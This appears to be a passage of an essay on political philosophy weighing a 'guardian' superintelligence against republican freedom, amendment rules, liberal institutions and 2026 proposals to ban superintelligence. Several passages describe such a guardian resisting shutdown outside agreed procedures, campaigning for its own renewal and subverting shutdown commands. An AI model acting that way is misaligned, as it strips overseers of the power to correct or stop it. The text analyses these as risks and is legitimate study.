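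Sparrow argues that people are unfree under a superintelligence that could harm them if it wanted to, even if its designers guarantee that it never will want to. A friendly AI that interfered only when this served people's interests would still leave them unfree, because a dictator who does the same is still a dictator. He sees some merit in having the AI ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, but he points out that citizens can overthrow a government whose reasons do not convince them, a further check that nobody would have on a superintelligence.

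Sparrow also uses Pettit's test that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to try to please a superintelligence, as dogs please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while wondering how it will react. This seems less likely under a guardian with a short mandate, because flattering it would not change whether a person had invaded a neighbour's land. But people would have a reason to flatter whoever could rewrite its mandate.

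Pettit requires only that people can "more or less effectively" contest a decision, whereas Sparrow also requires that they can overthrow whoever made it. A small minority in a large democracy cannot hope to overthrow the government, but it can win a case in court, and most people would call its members free. Sparrow could reply that a court's ruling counts only because the government obeys it, and that the government obeys partly because the citizens as a whole could remove it. If a court ruled against a guardian, only the guardian's own design would make it comply. The disagreement is therefore about whether that design could replace the threat of revolt in making those who hold power obey the courts.

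### Rules in place of revolt

A defender of the guardian can argue that people could be free under it even if they cannot remove it. Luck quotes a definition by Arnold and Harris, on which power is arbitrary if no effective rules or procedures reliably give the people under it control over its use. The definition doesn't mention revolt. The guardian's makers could publish its mandate, leave it no discretion, let anyone appeal against its decisions and give people a procedure for changing the mandate. If engineers could also prove that the guardian cannot act outside those rules, the rules would bind it more reliably than any constitution binds a government, since officials sometimes ignore constitutions. Pettit wondered whether only god-like or "machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he described, though Luck allows that this may be a figure of speech.

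Sparrow agrees that people would still be free if the AI could not act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. A guardian's defenders don't need to settle whether it would be an agent. They would prefer a mere mechanism, because it could not be anyone's master, although the people who controlled it might be.

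Republicans have a reason to want a guardian as well as a reason to fear one, because it would also free people from other masters. Pettit worries about domination by private people as well as by the state. A country beside a much stronger neighbour has to be careful what it says and whom it trades with, even in years when the neighbour leaves it alone. If a guardian made invasion impossible, the weaker country could speak and trade more freely.

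This argument is weaker when somebody has to interpret the rules, for example to decide whether a Chinese police arrest in Taiwan is an invasion. If the guardian decides, it has discretion, at least in unclear cases. Letting a panel of judges decide moves that discretion to the panel, and people are then free only if they can contest its rulings and eventually replace its members. A narrower mandate helps, because a ban on releasing smallpox leaves much less to interpret than "no harm without consent".

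Shutdown is a greater difficulty, because Neyman's watchman would resist it outside the agreed procedure. If the watchman misread its mandate and started destroying the laboratories that make vaccines, it would resist doctors trying to disable it just as it would resist generals planning a war. The doctors would have to use the procedure, and if that took a year, the watchman could go on destroying laboratories in the meantime. Reliable enforcement entrenches bad rules as well as good ones, so how free people are depends largely on the amendment rule.

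### The dilemma of amendment

Someone can capture the guardian if its mandate is too easy to amend, and the founders' mistakes become permanent if it is too hard. To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose five powers vote independently on amendments. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a correction the mandate needs, and a 10% chance of supporting an amendment that would hand the guardian to one faction.

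| Votes needed | Needed correction passes | Capture succeeds on one attempt | Capture succeeds within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 8% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The last column matters because a faction needs to capture the guardian only once, after which it would abolish the amendment rule. A correction that fails can be proposed again. If four votes are enough, a correction has a 93% chance of passing within two attempts.

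These figures make a demanding rule look better than it is, because real votes are not independent. A country that profits from a mistake will always vote against correcting it. If one of the five does so, a rule of unanimity never corrects the mistake, and a rule of four votes corrects it on only 41% of attempts. A threshold of four or fewer would let four powers rob the fifth if they had a common interest in doing so, so no threshold protects everybody. The founders could put some matters beyond any vote, such as a ban on giving one country command of the guardian, but then any mistake they made about those matters would be permanent.

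The proposals answer the dilemma differently. Neyman's rule requires consensus among the major powers, so the watchman continues unchanged when they disagree, and any one of them that wants to keep it can veto everyone's release from it. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send amendments that people had voted for, which is closer to what Pettit wants, provided that the right people have votes.

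Deciding who gets a vote is much harder when voters can copy themselves. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI had one vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could buy the election. They suggest denying votes to AIs that only do their owners' bidding, capping AIs' total share of votes, or limiting how fast AIs reproduce. They expect many such rules would need constitutional protection against ordinary majorities. A guardian that people could change by voting would therefore still need some rules that an ordinary majority could not alter.

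Goertzel's planned handover would give people a new master, since the Nanny must pass control to a more intelligent machine. Dalrymple's timer is the best answer on a republican view, because the system stops unless people choose to restart it. People would have roughly as much control over it as voters have over a government that must win the next election.

Automatic expiry has its own dangers. If renewal needed everyone's consent, one government could threaten to let the guardian lapse unless the others gave it territory. If renewal needed only a majority, that majority could demand territory from a minority that feared being left unprotected. As the expiry date approached, governments might prepare for the war that would become possible without the guardian. The makers would also have to forbid the guardian from campaigning for renewal, since a superintelligence could presumably win any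 debate.

People also have to be able to manage without the guardian. A patient who will die without a ventilator has the right to switch it off, but that right gives her little control over her life. If people disband their armies and forget how to keep the peace themselves, they may renew the guardian however badly it behaves. Forethought's guardians could switch themselves off once space had been settled, because distance would then protect each galaxy from the others. On Earth, people would have to build some other protection while the guardian was still running.

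### Keeping the institutions people already have

Goldstein and Salib do not want such a handover of power. They argue that people should use markets and democracy to govern the far future, including a civilisation spread across the stars, and adapt these institutions as new problems appear. They compare those who now predict permanent catastrophe to Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, but did not foresee how markets and democratic governments would respond, for example with the welfare state.

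Goldstein and Salib's argument about correcting mistakes is the part of their case most relevant to a guardian. They argue that voters don't have to know which policy is best. Voters need only notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, and the losers accept the result because they expect another chance. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct mistakes will be worth more in the far future, because there will be more uncertainty about which policies work and because a dictator might live for a very long time. A guardian that nobody could vote out would lack this advantage.

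They also discuss a proposal in which most of the world's powers create an institution with overwhelming military strength and use AI to hold it to agreed goals. They object that no institution in history has had such dominance, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent it. They also find it unclear why people in a pluralist system would accept such an institution, when contracts, elections and legislation already let them make commitments of varying strength. They don't discuss guardians, but Neyman's watchman would be an institution of this kind with fewer goals.

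Another reason for concern comes from selectorate theory, which they use to explain why democracies serve the public. In this theory, leaders spend money on public goods, such as roads and schools, when they need many people's support to stay in office. A leader who needs only a few supporters can bribe them instead. A guardian with a decisive advantage needs nobody's support, so no political incentive would correct it if its design went wrong.

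A guardian could also weaken human rulers' incentive to share power. In a model by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, which Goldstein and Salib use, the rich agree to democracy because the poor might revolt. A promise by the rich to tax themselves would not be credible, since they could break it once the danger had passed, but an extension of the vote is hard to take back. A guardian that prevented all political violence would also prevent revolutions. Existing democracies might survive this, but the subjects of a dictator would lose their main threat against him. Neyman's ban on AI-assisted permanent tyranny partly addresses this problem, but it requires his watchman to judge governments.

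Goldstein and Salib's argument is strong within countries that already have liberal institutions. It applies less well to relations between countries, because Poles can't vote out a Russian government that threatens them. The liberal galaxy they imagine has basic constitutional rules that keep its many governments at peace, but somebody would have to enforce those rules over distances at which Forethought thinks punishment comes too late. Elections also can't correct a mistake that kills all the voters, as an engineered plague could.

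In their own numerical example, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20% chance of achieving half the value of the best possible future, so the takeover is worth 10% on average. Liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45%, which is clearly better. This comparison assumes that the institutions survive. If they had only a chance q of surviving, they would be worth 45% × q, which is still better than 10% as long as q is above about 22%. A takeover is also a worse alternative to liberal institutions than a guardian founded by treaty. Someone who accepts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis could believe that q is low and that such a guardian has better prospects than the takeover. But they would also need a good estimate of the guardian's chance of failure, which nobody has.

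### A guardian or a ruler

Others accept a guardian because, if a single superintelligence is going to end up in charge anyway, people will have more to decide under one that only enforces boundaries than under one that manages everything. They could still choose their own laws, religions and economies, and make mistakes that a wise ruler would not allow.

Luck notes that freedom in Pettit's sense comes in degrees, which depend on how many choices it covers and how secure each one is. If engineers could prevent a guardian from acting outside its mandate, it would therefore dominate people in fewer choices than a ruler would, though a strict republican might object that the two machines are equally strong and so equally masters. Engineers cannot yet guarantee that limit, and if the guardian left people alone only because it had no present wish to interfere, they would be no freer than the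 ruler's subjects.

Luck makes a bolder defence by accepting that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denying that this must be bad. He observes that Sparrow's argument would apply to a perfectly good God, whom nobody could overthrow either. Anyone who would be glad if such a God existed must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a rich and decadent humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation close to building a superintelligence. A superintelligence that could act against humanity's interests would stop this, while one that never could would let it happen. Luck thinks the first is plainly better. Parents likewise have power over their children that the children cannot control.

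The alien example supports a guardian better than it supports Luck's general conclusion. A machine with a mandate against conquest would stop the attack without judging what is right in the rest of life, as long as its makers had counted aliens as agents. The comparison with parents is weaker because children grow up, and Luck says that what is permissible with children may not be permissible with adults. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of agent to hold such power.

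Sparrow also admits that people might sometimes have good reason to accept this status, but wants them to see it as a threat rather than a promise. That seems the right way to see a guardian. A guardian is easy to prefer to a ruler that manages everything, but that is no reason to build one if people can avoid both. Liberal institutions are the better choice wherever people can survive their mistakes and correct them. The case for a guardian is strongest for the few dangers where a single mistake would be irreversible, and even then its supporters must show that narrower safeguards would fail.

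### Human control in the politics of 2026

Politicians have recently made demands that a guardian might not meet. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026 from the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". One of the four proposed safeguards is that people can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Burnham was concerned with AIs that improve themselves without human direction, not with guardians. Britain will seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency next year.

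Neyman's watchman would allow this only after every major power had agreed, which many people would not call control. Dalrymple's timer comes closer to control, though people would have to wait for it to run out. Burnham also wants elected governments to shape AI's future, but the major powers whose agreement Neyman requires would include China, whose people don't choose their government in competitive elections.

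A bill proposed in the United States goes further and would ban anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, defines a superintelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the first kind only as exceeding human ability, but the ban would cover a superintelligent guardian under either wording.

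The second definition could also cover an enforcer made of narrow programs, if it was strong enough to defeat any government. A mandate forbidding it to overthrow anyone would not exempt it, because the definition depends on what a system can do. In this respect the bill resembles Pettit's theory, in which an agent's power also matters regardless of whether the agent intends to use it.

The bill would also ban less capable systems that show signs of danger. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive humans and a system's ability to modify its own functions. A guardian that kept improving itself to stay ahead of its rivals would have the second. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* adds the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which nearly every guardian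 would need to defend itself.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill seems to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It also points out that one trait the bill lists is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say current models already have. A guardian's supporters could hardly make the first objection, because the guardian would stop researchers from building rival AIs that had not yet harmed anyone.

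The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it passed, it would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so an American government could not join China in building a guardian without changing the law. President Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call. A government with that view would probably not share control of a guardian with China, though it might build its own.
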